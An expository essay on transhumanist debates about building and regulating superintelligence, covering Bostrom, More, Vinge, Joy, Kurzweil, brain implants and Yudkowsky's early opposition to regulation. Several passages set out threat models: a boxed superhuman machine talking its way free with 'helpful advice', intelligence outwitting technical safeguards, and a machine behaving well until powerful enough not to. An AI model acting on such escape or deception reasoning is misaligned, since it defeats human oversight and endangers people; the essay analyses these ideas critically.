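# Transhumanist views on building superintelligent machines and on regulating them

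## What transhumanists want and why superintelligence matters to them

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, including ageing and death. It became an organised movement around 1990, at first mostly in California and on email lists, and has since drawn in philosophers, computer scientists, artists and many amateurs. Many transhumanists expect people to build machines far more intelligent than any human, and see such machines as the quickest way to achieve everything else they hope for. Some were also among the first to argue that these machines could cause human extinction. For more than twenty years, transhumanists have disagreed about whether governments should regulate, delay or forbid the building of superintelligent machines, or not intervene.

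### Terms

Enhancement means using technology to raise a person's abilities, health or lifespan above the normal human range. A drug that gave a healthy adult perfect recall would count, but spectacles do not, because they only restore ordinary sight. A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose capacities far exceed any present human's. In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) says a posthuman could be a person who has changed by many small steps or a wholly artificial intelligence.

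A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, which for Bostrom include general wisdom and social skill as well as science. He distinguishes a weak form, a human-like mind running faster, from a strong form that can think in ways no human could at any speed, just as speeding up a dog's brain would not produce a human intellect. To count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine only has to do roughly any intellectual task a human can.

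The Singularity is the expected point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes further change too fast or too strange to predict. Bostrom points out that speed and strangeness are separate claims and that each needs its own argument. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or humanity, want. In 2003, transhumanists used the term "friendly AI". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential.

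### From Huxley to the singularitarians

The biologist Julian Huxley appears to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism" for a belief of this kind. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, he called human life throughout history "a wretched makeshift, rooted in ignorance" and proposed that the whole species could transcend itself through education, a better social environment, techniques of spiritual development and a concerted policy against population growth. The essay doesn't mention thinking machines or a cure for ageing, and Huxley expected "man remaining man" after this change.

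The people who took over the word wanted something more radical and trusted the state much less. Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, and the largely libertarian transhumanists who gathered around the institute were called Extropians. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom, who was there, describes their email list as more important than their conferences. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s, and he considers its best discussions far better than anything then in print, though he admits that the quality varied.

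Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that universities might take seriously. In March 1998 Bostrom posted a draft of its principles, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (1998), to the Extropians' email list and asked for comments. Twelve days later he announced the version "that will have to do for now" in a message headed *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998). *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) has twenty-two authors, including both More and Bostrom, so the association and the Extropians were never separate camps. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

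Singularitarians were another group within transhumanism. The word began in 1991 as a label for anyone who believed in the Singularity. By about 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing down singularitarian principles, it meant someone who worked to bring the Singularity about and make it go well. Singularitarians reasoned that all technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that produces more intelligence matters more than any other.

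### What they hold in common

Transhumanists treat ageing and death as problems to solve. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, wrote of the "absurdity of meekly accepting" natural limits to the lifespan. The artist Natasha Vita-More goes further and classes ageing as a disease in the current text of *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, which she first wrote in 1983. In the FAQ, Bostrom noted that about 150,000 people die every day and estimated that delaying life extension and the technologies behind it by a week would lead to a million avoidable deaths. He asked advocates of bans and moratoria to consider this figure. It is too high because it includes every death in the week, even those from causes a treatment would not prevent, such as road accidents, and assumes that the treatment would reach the whole world on the day of its discovery. Bostrom concedes that access would lag, but sees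 this as a further reason to hurry.

They also hold that human nature is unfinished. Max More called humanity a transitory stage in the evolution of intelligence. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) observed that nearly all political thinking treats the human condition as constant, and he rejected that assumption. He argues that a chimpanzee cannot grasp what it would miss by never reading philosophy, and that humans may be in the same position toward ways of living that their brains cannot support. He also draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. If Lewis is right, some posthuman goods may already be values for people who cannot yet picture them, and pursuing those goods would not betray anything people now care about. This gives people a reason to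 explore posthuman ways of living, though some of those could be dreadful.

Transhumanists hold that minds need not be biological. Bostrom says it is widely accepted that a person survives as long as memories, values and dispositions persist and earlier stages of the person help to cause later ones. If so, it matters little whether the person runs on neurons or silicon, provided both are conscious. Transhumanists therefore extend moral concern to artificial minds, and Baily and colleagues include future artificial intellects among the beings whose well-being they advocate. Bostrom also imagines painlessly killing six billion people and instantly replacing them with six billion similar ones, which he condemns because the people alive now are not disposable. He wants them to have the option of becoming posthuman themselves.

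Finally, individuals may choose or refuse their own enhancements. Baily and colleagues list memory aids, life extension, reproductive technology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) among the choices they would leave to each person. These are all choices about oneself or about having children, whereas building a superintelligence affects everyone. Bostrom accepts that free choice may need limits where a choice heavily affects other people.

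### Risk and government in the founding texts

In the 1995 edition of the *Principles*, More was openly hostile to the state. He praised the free market, listed democracy with feudalism and tribalism among the systems people are evolving away from, and promised to resist anyone who used "the institutionalized coercion of the State" to impose a judgement about safety. In the 1998 edition he kept the promise but removed its reference to the State, dropped the praise of the market, and narrowed his scepticism from "political solutions" to coercive ones. He also endorsed "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", while refusing to cringe before the unfamiliar. That edition held that suppressing bad ideas by force is more dangerous than the ideas themselves, which More (2003) softened in *Principles of Extropy* to the claim that it "can be as dangerous".

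The risks More discusses in 1995 and 1998 are mostly ones people take with their own bodies and minds. He wants each person to weigh those risks and take responsibility for the result. That rule is reasonable for an untested memory drug, but it does not settle what to do about a machine whose failure would harm people who never agreed to the experiment. His insistence on respecting the self-direction of others could support a limit on such a machine about as easily as a right to build it. He was hardly thinking of this case, since artificial intelligence comes tenth in his 1998 list of fifteen technologies that will speed up change.

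The Declaration changed more than the *Principles* did. A clause in Bostrom's March 1998 draft favors openness to new technology over attempts to "ban or prohibit it". A later clause says it would be tragic if needless prohibitions cost humanity the benefits, and equally tragic if a disaster involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent life. The 2005 journal version of Bostrom's history still includes the clause against bans, but the text that the board of Humanity+ (the association's later name) adopted in March 2009 does not. The new text warns of scenarios that would destroy "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable", calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks, and says policy should take risks and opportunities equally seriously. It doesn't endorse a ban, but after 2009 a transhumanist could support one without contradicting the Declaration.

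Bostrom's position is the most detailed. He calls superintelligence "especially worth promoting", partly because it could help people defend themselves against other dangers such as weaponised nanotechnology. But he also thinks that a superintelligence with goals indifferent to human welfare could cause extinction, and that one built to serve a small group would be nearly as bad. He puts the chance of some existential disaster before anyone becomes posthuman at 20 per cent or more. He therefore writes that anyone who builds a superintelligence "should be required to make a strong case" beforehand that switching it on is safer than the alternatives, though he does not specify who should require this. In his history, he suggests that launching such a machine without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safeguards could count as a crime against humanity, a phrase he turns against bioethicists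 who had wanted to apply it to inheritable genetic changes. How long a delay would be worth the lives lost during it depends on how much safety it would add, and the FAQ has no estimate of that.

### Why machines looked like the fastest route

Transhumanists have discussed several ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence. People might improve their brains with drugs, implants or genetic changes. They might scan a brain in enough detail to run it as software, which transhumanists call uploading. They might gradually merge with their machines, as Max More expected when he wrote of "integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves". Or engineers might program an artificial mind from scratch.

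Bostrom thought it would take at least forty or fifty years to develop and test inheritable genetic enhancements and for enough enhanced children to grow up, and he expected other methods to overtake them first. Uploading a mind needs a scan that records the connections among roughly 100 billion neurons, a working model of each type of neuron, and a computer powerful enough to run the result. The same computer could run an artificial mind just as well, without any scanning. Bostrom expected the most ambitious kinds of scan to need molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. A common guess in 2003 was that the first general-purpose assembler would arrive around 2018, but none had been built by the end of that year.

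Computers, meanwhile, kept getting faster at a regular pace. Bostrom's high estimate of the brain's processing power is 10^17 instructions a second, which he got by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 10 computer instructions per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10^14 from the processing done in the retina. IBM's Blue Gene/L, then under construction, was to reach about 2 × 10^14. Getting from there to the high estimate requires a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings, which would take between thirteen and fourteen years at one doubling every eighteen months.

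All of this concerns hardware, and a computer as fast as a brain is useless if nobody knows what program to run on it. Bostrom admitted that the software was much harder to forecast. Many transhumanists were still persuaded by an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that it would happen within thirty years. Others in the movement thought a sudden leap unlikely, and still do.

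Good's argument implies that superintelligence could provide the other things transhumanists want, including a cure for ageing and the means of uploading, which gives people who want to outlive this century a reason to want it. It also implies that the danger would come sooner. If superintelligent machines arrive before people have enhanced themselves, unenhanced people will have to get the machines' goals right.

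### Kinds of regulation

People arguing about regulating superintelligence often conflate very different measures. Relinquishment means deciding not to develop a technology at all. A moratorium halts development for a limited time or until developers meet stated conditions. If nobody could ever meet those conditions, the moratorium amounts to relinquishment. In 2003, Bostrom opposed a blanket ban on dangerous technologies but left room for bans that outsiders can verify, and he noted that better surveillance might one day make more bans verifiable. He preferred to influence the order in which technologies arrive, speeding up protective ones and delaying harmful ones. Governments can do some of that through research funding, without banning anything.

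Licensing and safety standards let development go ahead for those who get permission or pass tests. Bostrom's demand for a strong case before launch is a measure of this kind. Liability makes developers pay for harm after they cause it, which fits More's emphasis on personal responsibility. It is a weak safeguard against superintelligence, because no one could bring a claim against a developer whose mistake killed everyone. Public oversight gives elected or otherwise accountable bodies a say in what developers build and who benefits, and it can accompany any of the other measures.

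Transhumanists disagree about regulation. The early Extropians wanted as little compulsion as possible, and More later proposed the Proactionary Principle, a rule for judging new technologies that puts the freedom to innovate first. The sociologist James Hughes, who became the World Transhumanist Association's secretary, argued in 2004 for a "democratic transhumanism" in which government tests technologies for safety and makes sure everyone can have them. Yudkowsky, who began by looking for the fastest route to the Singularity, eventually called for an international ban on building superintelligence.

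## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies and Ray Kurzweil's answer

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that people should give up some kinds of research because the resulting technologies could end the human race. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that autumn and has been refining his reply ever since. Seven years before Joy's essay, Vernor Vinge had argued that people could not prevent superhuman intelligence, even if they feared it.

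### Vinge on why bans would fail

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, conceded that greater-than-human intelligence might be impossible. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the best computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might stall before anyone closed the gap. But he thought such intelligence would come if it was possible, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the next step only ensures that someone else takes it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

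Vinge was just as doubtful about containing a superhuman machine. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also thought that building rules into the machine's mind would fail, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able, and people competing with each other would choose the version without them.

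The argument from competition works best for small steps. A faster chip benefits whoever gets it first, whatever happens later. The final step is different on Vinge's account, because a superhuman machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed this would have nothing to gain by winning the race. Competition could therefore lead people to take the final step only if they disbelieved Vinge or didn't recognize the step as final. Vinge expected that they wouldn't recognize it, and imagined the researchers protesting afterwards that they had been "just tweaking some parameters".

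Vinge thought people could not prevent superhuman intelligence, but he asked whether they could choose how it began. He recommended more work on what he called intelligence amplification, making people cleverer, alone or in groups, with computers, networks and eventually links into the brain. He expected this to be easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. Most of his proposals were modest, such as admitting teams of people and computers to chess tournaments and developing office networks that would make a group more effective than its members. He did not want less research on AI.

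Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, since people would take part in the change, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

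### Joy's argument

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of his next book, which predicted that people would gain near immortality by becoming one with robotic technology. The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. It described people handing more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

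Joy's argument begins with self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a microscopic robot can make copies of itself that make further copies. The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials, secret information or large-scale programmes, which largely limited them to states. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need none of these, so that small groups could cause disasters with knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing the new technologies for profit and had no financial incentive to publicise the dangers.

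Joy considered defences against these technologies but rejected them. Drexler had suggested nanomachines that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy replied that they might attack the life they were meant to protect. He thought shields against engineered germs or robots would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, which meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

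Robots fit this argument less well than germs do. Someone who releases a plague is misusing a tool, whereas a superintelligent machine could do harm even if its makers meant well. Joy's evidence for the danger from such machines is also weaker. He quotes Moravec, who compared humans facing superior robots to the South American marsupials that northern mammals wiped out, and adds from his own career that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. A ban on superintelligence could be easier to enforce than a ban on engineered plagues, which anyone with a small laboratory might make. As long as superintelligence requires a great deal of computing power, governments might have to stop only a few people. Joy thought this limit would be gone by about 2030, when he expected people to mass-produce computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

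In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute again links the danger of superintelligence to that of other technologies. He argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is its raw power and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not a machine ever escapes control. If he is right, even a superintelligence that always obeyed people could bring about what Joy feared.

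Joy thought relinquishment was feasible because governments had done it before. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally because it reasoned that they would be hard to create but then easy for terrorists or hostile states to copy. A treaty against biological weapons followed in 1972, and one against chemical weapons in 1993. Joy also described a failed attempt, the Baruch Plan, which the American government proposed in 1946 and which grew out of a scheme to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs.

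Joy acknowledged that inspection would be harder for the newer technologies than it had been for nuclear work. Nuclear work could be separated fairly well into civilian and military parts, and inspectors could measure radioactivity. The newer technologies do not divide that way, so inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would sacrifice some privacy and trade secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. He was uneasy about the government's role. In a footnote, he cited an argument that legal liability cannot control nanotechnology and remarked that this leaves only regulation, "not a comforting thought".

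### What Kurzweil accepts and what he rejects

Kurzweil shares many of Joy's fears. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he says that he helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention and that he regularly defends Joy's scenarios against sceptics. They differ over "the granularity of relinquishment", meaning how broad an area of technology people can and should give up. He takes Joy to want an end to research in whole fields such as nanotechnology. Joy's wording also allows a narrower reading, but he never lists the research he would stop, so Kurzweil had some reason to read him broadly.

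Kurzweil set out his reply at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicts that machines will match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and that people will then merge with them. He argues that nanotechnology is the result of a general trend toward miniaturisation and has no central project that a government could close. In his view, progress comes through hundreds of small steps, each harmless in itself, so only a worldwide totalitarian state that renounced the idea of progress could stop it. Joy had also noticed that "individually sensible advances" add up to great danger, but he took this as a reason to act early.

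The history of arms control only partly supports Kurzweil. Governments agreed to give up chemical weapons without giving up chemistry or needing a totalitarian state, so a free society can ban a particular product and still have a large industry. But armies could do without these weapons, and some governments still cheated. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme, which Joy leaves out when he calls the American decision to give up biological weapons a "shining example". Superintelligence would be far more tempting, because it promises wealth and cures as well as military power. A ban on it would need better inspection than the biological treaty has. Such inspection would fall far short of totalitarianism, but most companies would not welcome it.

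On AI in particular, Kurzweil (2024) writes in *The Promise and Peril of AI* that it is very difficult to restrict any fundamental capability usefully, because the idea of general intelligence is so broad. He doesn't oppose all regulation, and in the same essay he calls the European Union's AI Act and the safety declaration that 28 countries made at Bletchley in 2023 encouraging signs. He expects early rules to contain mistakes and cares most about how quickly policymakers can correct them.

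### Would a ban drive research underground?

Kurzweil also argues that a ban would leave dangerous technology to people who ignore the ban, giving terrorists a monopoly on deadly expertise and denying responsible scientists the tools to build defences. *Open the Future*, from IEET, a technology-ethics institute with transhumanist roots, likewise warns that attempts to prevent a singularity push the work into secretive agencies and large corporations. But it rejects Kurzweil's fatalism and insists that people can and should choose the future they want.

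How much work could go underground depends on how easy it is to hide, and a college laboratory that makes viruses is far easier to hide than a building full of computers drawing as much power as a town. Kurzweil's favourite precedent also counts against him on this point. In 1975 biologists observed a moratorium on gene splicing for ten months, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. He reports that scientists followed the rules strictly and that thirty years passed without a reported accident. He doesn't mention any underground gene splicing during the pause. He concludes from the episode that well-defined, temporary moratoria may sometimes be necessary, while broad ones do harm.

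In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. The proposed halt appeared temporary and fairly narrow, and it was four months shorter than the one Kurzweil had praised, but he refused to sign. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a criterion, that companies and countries that paused might fall far behind those that did not, and that a pause would delay work on medicine, education and clean energy. He preferred measures that addressed the signers' specific concerns.

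The complaint about vagueness is fair, and better drafting could answer it. The complaint about rivals is harder to answer, and it marks a difference from 1975, when gene splicing was not yet an industry. It also applies to almost any worthwhile limit on AI, including the tailored ones Kurzweil prefers, if obeying the limit puts a company at any disadvantage. Kurzweil makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, saying that few people would want their own side to observe a ban that the enemy ignored. He notes that by 2024 every major military power except China had declined to endorse the campaign against such weapons, and China supported a ban only on using them, not on developing them.

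### The cost in cures

Kurzweil asks whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research on their treatment has stopped because somebody might misuse it. He estimates that delaying heart disease treatments by a year would lead to a million American deaths. He also blames environmental campaigners for delaying golden rice, a crop with added vitamin A, by at least five years, while about half a million children a year were going blind because they lacked the vitamin. Joy said golden rice was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care.

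These examples are arguments against giving up biotechnology, which few people propose. They are much weaker arguments against a ban on superintelligence, because a government could forbid the most powerful general systems and still permit software that designs drugs. The ban would then prevent only the extra cures that superintelligence would have brought, and their number depends on how much medical progress is limited by thinking. *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, points out that a drug which looks excellent on a computer still needs testing in living bodies. Such tests take time however clever the designer is, so a short delay in building superintelligence would do less harm to medical progress, though still some.

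Kurzweil is also inconsistent about how much effect regulation has. When critics suggest that governments will stop the Singularity, he answers that regulation has had no measurable effect on the trends he describes. When the Bush administration restricted funding for embryonic stem cell research, for instance, scientists made quick progress with other kinds of cell. But when he argues for looser medical rules, he says that they delay treatments by five to ten years and kill people. Both claims can be true, since rules may delay particular products without changing the general trend. If so, a government could delay a superintelligent machine without stopping progress in general, which is what many advocates of a moratorium want.

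### Narrow limits and defences

Kurzweil proposes "fine-grained relinquishment" instead of broad bans. Engineers would agree never to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment, a rule he takes from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. Any device that did copy itself would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server each time, so its owners could cut it off. He expects determined attackers to get round such safeguards eventually, so he also wants to spend heavily on defence. He told Congress it should invest tens of billions of dollars a year, at first mainly in antiviral medicine.

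Kurzweil cites computer viruses as evidence that defence can keep up. When these self-copying programs first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they ran on, but an unregulated industry learned to contain them. He estimates that the harm they do is less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers. One could object that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but Kurzweil says this strengthens his case, because people would release fewer lethal programs and would fight them harder.

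But the software industry learned by being attacked and then repairing the damage. Kurzweil describes nanorobots that could spread quietly around the world and then double fifty times in about ninety minutes, multiplying a thousand trillionfold. Nobody could learn from a first attack of that kind. Elsewhere in the book, he accepts that people cannot rely on trial and error against existential risks, and he proposes having defences in place beforehand. That may be right for germs and nanorobots, if the defenders know what to prepare for.

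Kurzweil has no such answer for superintelligence. An intelligent machine could talk or think its way past a central server, and he holds that a greater intelligence will always get round the precautions of a lesser one, so no purely technical safeguard can work. He thinks the best people can do is encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in their own societies and hope that machines built there will reflect those values. He admits that this is vague. His case for defence over prohibition thus leaves out the technology he considers the most dangerous of the three. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that Kurzweil should have followed his own reasoning further. Hibbard's *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* argues that defences against dangerous AI are "very difficult but necessary" too, and proposes regulating AI and building law-abiding machines to help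 find machines that are not. Yudkowsky, who also answered Joy, opposed regulating AI at that time.

Kurzweil relies instead on the market. Companies build AI to solve people's problems, and each new version has to win customers before anyone pays for the next, so he expects the machines to be useful and to embody widely held values. In a 2024 essay, he called this "one hopeful argument". It works for faults that customers can see, but a machine that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise would still win customers. Customers also have little reason to reject a product that harms only strangers, and some customers will be armies. Kurzweil says in the same essay that military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and could neglect safety as a result. A sympathetic reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares his dislike of making innovators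 ask permission but worries that his view "may be naive", and wants clear rules and an accountable government to enforce them.

### How merging is supposed to work

Another reason Kurzweil worries less than Joy about control is that he doesn't expect people and machines to remain divided, with one side having to control the other. He says superintelligence will share human values because it will be us.

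Kurzweil's forecast begins with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each generation of information technology makes the next one easier to design, so its price falls exponentially. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or one every sixteen months. He expects similar progress in miniature engineering to let people attach some of this power to their brains.

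The neocortex, the outer part of the brain, handles language and abstract thought. It works in layers, and the higher layers deal with more abstract ideas. Kurzweil expects that during the 2030s tiny devices will link the top layers to computers elsewhere, which will simulate further layers above them. A person would then have thoughts too abstract for any present brain, much as humans can think about things that mice cannot. The new layers would also be about ten million times faster, because digital circuits run at billions of cycles a second and neurons at a few hundred. By the time the link exists, he expects the artificial part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 millions of times. Growing from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at his rate, so the arithmetic is at least consistent with a start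 early in the 2030s.

Kurzweil thinks people will experience these changes as an extension of themselves. Joy had raised the same prospect with his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

### Brain implants in 2026

The best-known company working on such links is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor on a screen by thinking. According to Vance's *The Merge*, Musk believes that Arbaugh is an early sign of a future in which humans and machines become one.

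On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration would let it begin a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reports that the participants will be people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that more than thirty people had taken part in the company's studies by then. A surgical robot threads flexible electrodes into the patient's brain and connects them to an implant in the skull, and software turns the recorded signals into commands. One participant with ALS, Bradford Smith, has used his implant to type. The device is still experimental, and the company hasn't announced the trial's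 size or length.

The implant is remarkable for people who cannot move or speak, but it is only a small step towards merging. In 1993 Vinge guessed that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million. Controlling a cursor or a keyboard is at the low end of that range. The implant also mainly carries signals out of the brain, whereas Kurzweil's extra layers would have to send signals that neurons could use back into it.

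More electrodes would help with the first problem, but each one does some damage. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that every thread displaces brain tissue. The patent, which Neuralink received on 17 November, describes a way to avoid this damage. Surgeons would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the brain and let them grow into it, then read them with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light. The patent does not show that the method works in people. Vinge had foreseen a deeper obstacle. An adult brain may not be able to make use of a fast new channel, and he suggested that a dense grid might have to be in place while an embryo's brain was forming. If so, only people not yet born could merge with machines, which would exclude the transhumanists who are counting on it.

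In 2024 Kurzweil predicted that within a decade simple brain interfaces would affect daily life much as smartphones do. For that to happen, the number of Neuralink users would have to grow from a few dozen to billions by about 2034.

### Objections to merging as a safeguard

If superintelligent machines arrive before people can merge with them, merging cannot make them safe. Kurzweil's own timetable puts the machines first. He expects that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it must pass for human in conversation, and says such a machine will already be far better than the best humans in most fields. He expects the brain link in the 2030s and the full merger around 2045. For some years, then, unmerged people would live alongside machines more capable than they are, which is the situation Joy feared.

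The gap may well be wider than Kurzweil thinks. A company can copy a new program to millions of computers in a day, but it has to test a new brain implant slowly, on patients and under a regulator's supervision. Kurzweil's forecasts about the human body have been less accurate than his forecasts about chips. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter about him, cites his 2009 claim that medicine would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which has not happened.

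Kurzweil could reply that the early machines will make merging possible. He expects self-improving AI, together with nanotechnology, to unite people with their machines during the 2030s. He also says that humanity is already a human-machine civilisation, so AI will never be separate from it. But the order of events matters more if AI designs the link. People would be letting a superhuman machine rebuild their brains before they shared its thoughts, so until then they would need another reason to trust it.

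Even if people do merge with machines in time, the biological part of the merged mind would still be the slow part. Kurzweil says that it will stay as it is while the rest grows exponentially, and that by the late 2030s thinking will be largely nonbiological. If the artificial part has a thousand times the brain's capacity, the brain contributes about 0.1 per cent of the whole, and at a million times its share is negligible. A merged mind that waited for its neurons before every decision would lose to one that did not, and to a machine with no neurons. Competition would therefore remove the human part, by the same reasoning Vinge used to show that it would remove safety rules from machines.

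Kurzweil recognizes the difficulty, asking in 2024 where human decision-making will be "when our own thoughts largely use nonbiological systems". He answers that it is better to work on making AI safe than to depend on an unstable distinction between humans and machines. This is sensible advice, but it means that merging with machines does not replace alignment, because the artificial part of a person needs good values as much as a separate machine would.

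In his fuller reply, Kurzweil argues that the brain's shrinking share doesn't matter, because the added layers would belong to the person as much as the old ones do. He counts any intelligence that comes out of human civilisation as human. Bostrom's conditions for a person's survival give this some support, since a gradual merger could meet them. But one condition is that the person's values persist, and the dispute is over whether they would.

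Joy thought people who moved into machines were much more likely to lose their humanity than to keep it. Vinge, who was far more sympathetic, had a similar worry about immortality. A mind that lives for thousands of years has to grow or repeat itself, and he wondered what "fellow-feeling" a mind that had grown enough could have with the person it used to be. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has since based a case against radical enhancement on similar concerns. Hillis's remark that people would get used to the changes is probably true, but people also get used to bad changes.

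Kurzweil answers that people who merge with machines will be more human than before. He told an interviewer that they would be funnier, sexier and better at music, and would exemplify "all the things that we value in humans to a greater degree". But someone can be funny, sexy and musical and care about nobody. Concern for people who have not merged would make a merged person safe to live beside, and more intelligence does not obviously bring more of that concern. Kurzweil concedes this when he writes that these methods will enhance intelligence "regardless of our values".

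It is also unclear whether keeping human values would be enough. Moravec, though enthusiastic, warned how dangerous a human could be after becoming an unbounded superintelligent robot, and the humans most eager to go first might not be the gentlest. Kurzweil proposes distributing the powers of AI widely, so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. This would address the threat of Vinge's sinister elite, but it would also put enormous power within reach of every small group that wanted it, which was Joy's original concern.

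Regulation would continue even if people merged with AI. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that once people have software running in their bodies and brains, governments will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it, and that the potential for abuse is obvious. He had rejected broad bans on technology because only a totalitarian state could enforce them, but if AI becomes part of people's minds, even the narrow rules he favours would require officials to inspect those minds.

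## Yudkowsky's 2001 case against regulating AI and Bill Hibbard's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared superintelligent machines more than Kurzweil did, also answered Joy's article. In June 2001 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit where he was a researcher, published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design for a safe AI. Yudkowsky (2001) accepted that a badly designed superintelligence could end human life, but he still wanted governments to leave AI research alone. His chapter on policy puts minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign beside "selective support", which means choosing the technology you like and trying to speed it up.

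By a "Friendly" AI, Yudkowsky meant an aligned one that would stay aligned even after becoming far more intelligent than its makers. He expected it to start as a "seed AI" and go through the intelligence explosion Good had described. This might happen so quickly, in what he called a "hard takeoff", that nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. If so, nearly everything depends on the goals of the first such machine, and whether a policy is good depends on who it makes likely to build that machine.

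### Why he thought regulation would do harm

Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, and he thought these researchers were the most likely to solve the safety problem. He considered a review board of distinguished scientists, which he thought could do some good even if it understood the subject less well than the average researcher, as long as at least one leading project understood it even less well than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on every other project, which he expected to do more harm than good.

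This argument assumes that people who are good at building AI will also be good at making it safe, and will bother to. Yudkowsky's own analysis gives some reason to doubt this, because he lists the intelligence needed to create AI separately from the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary. Someone could easily have plenty of one and little of the other.

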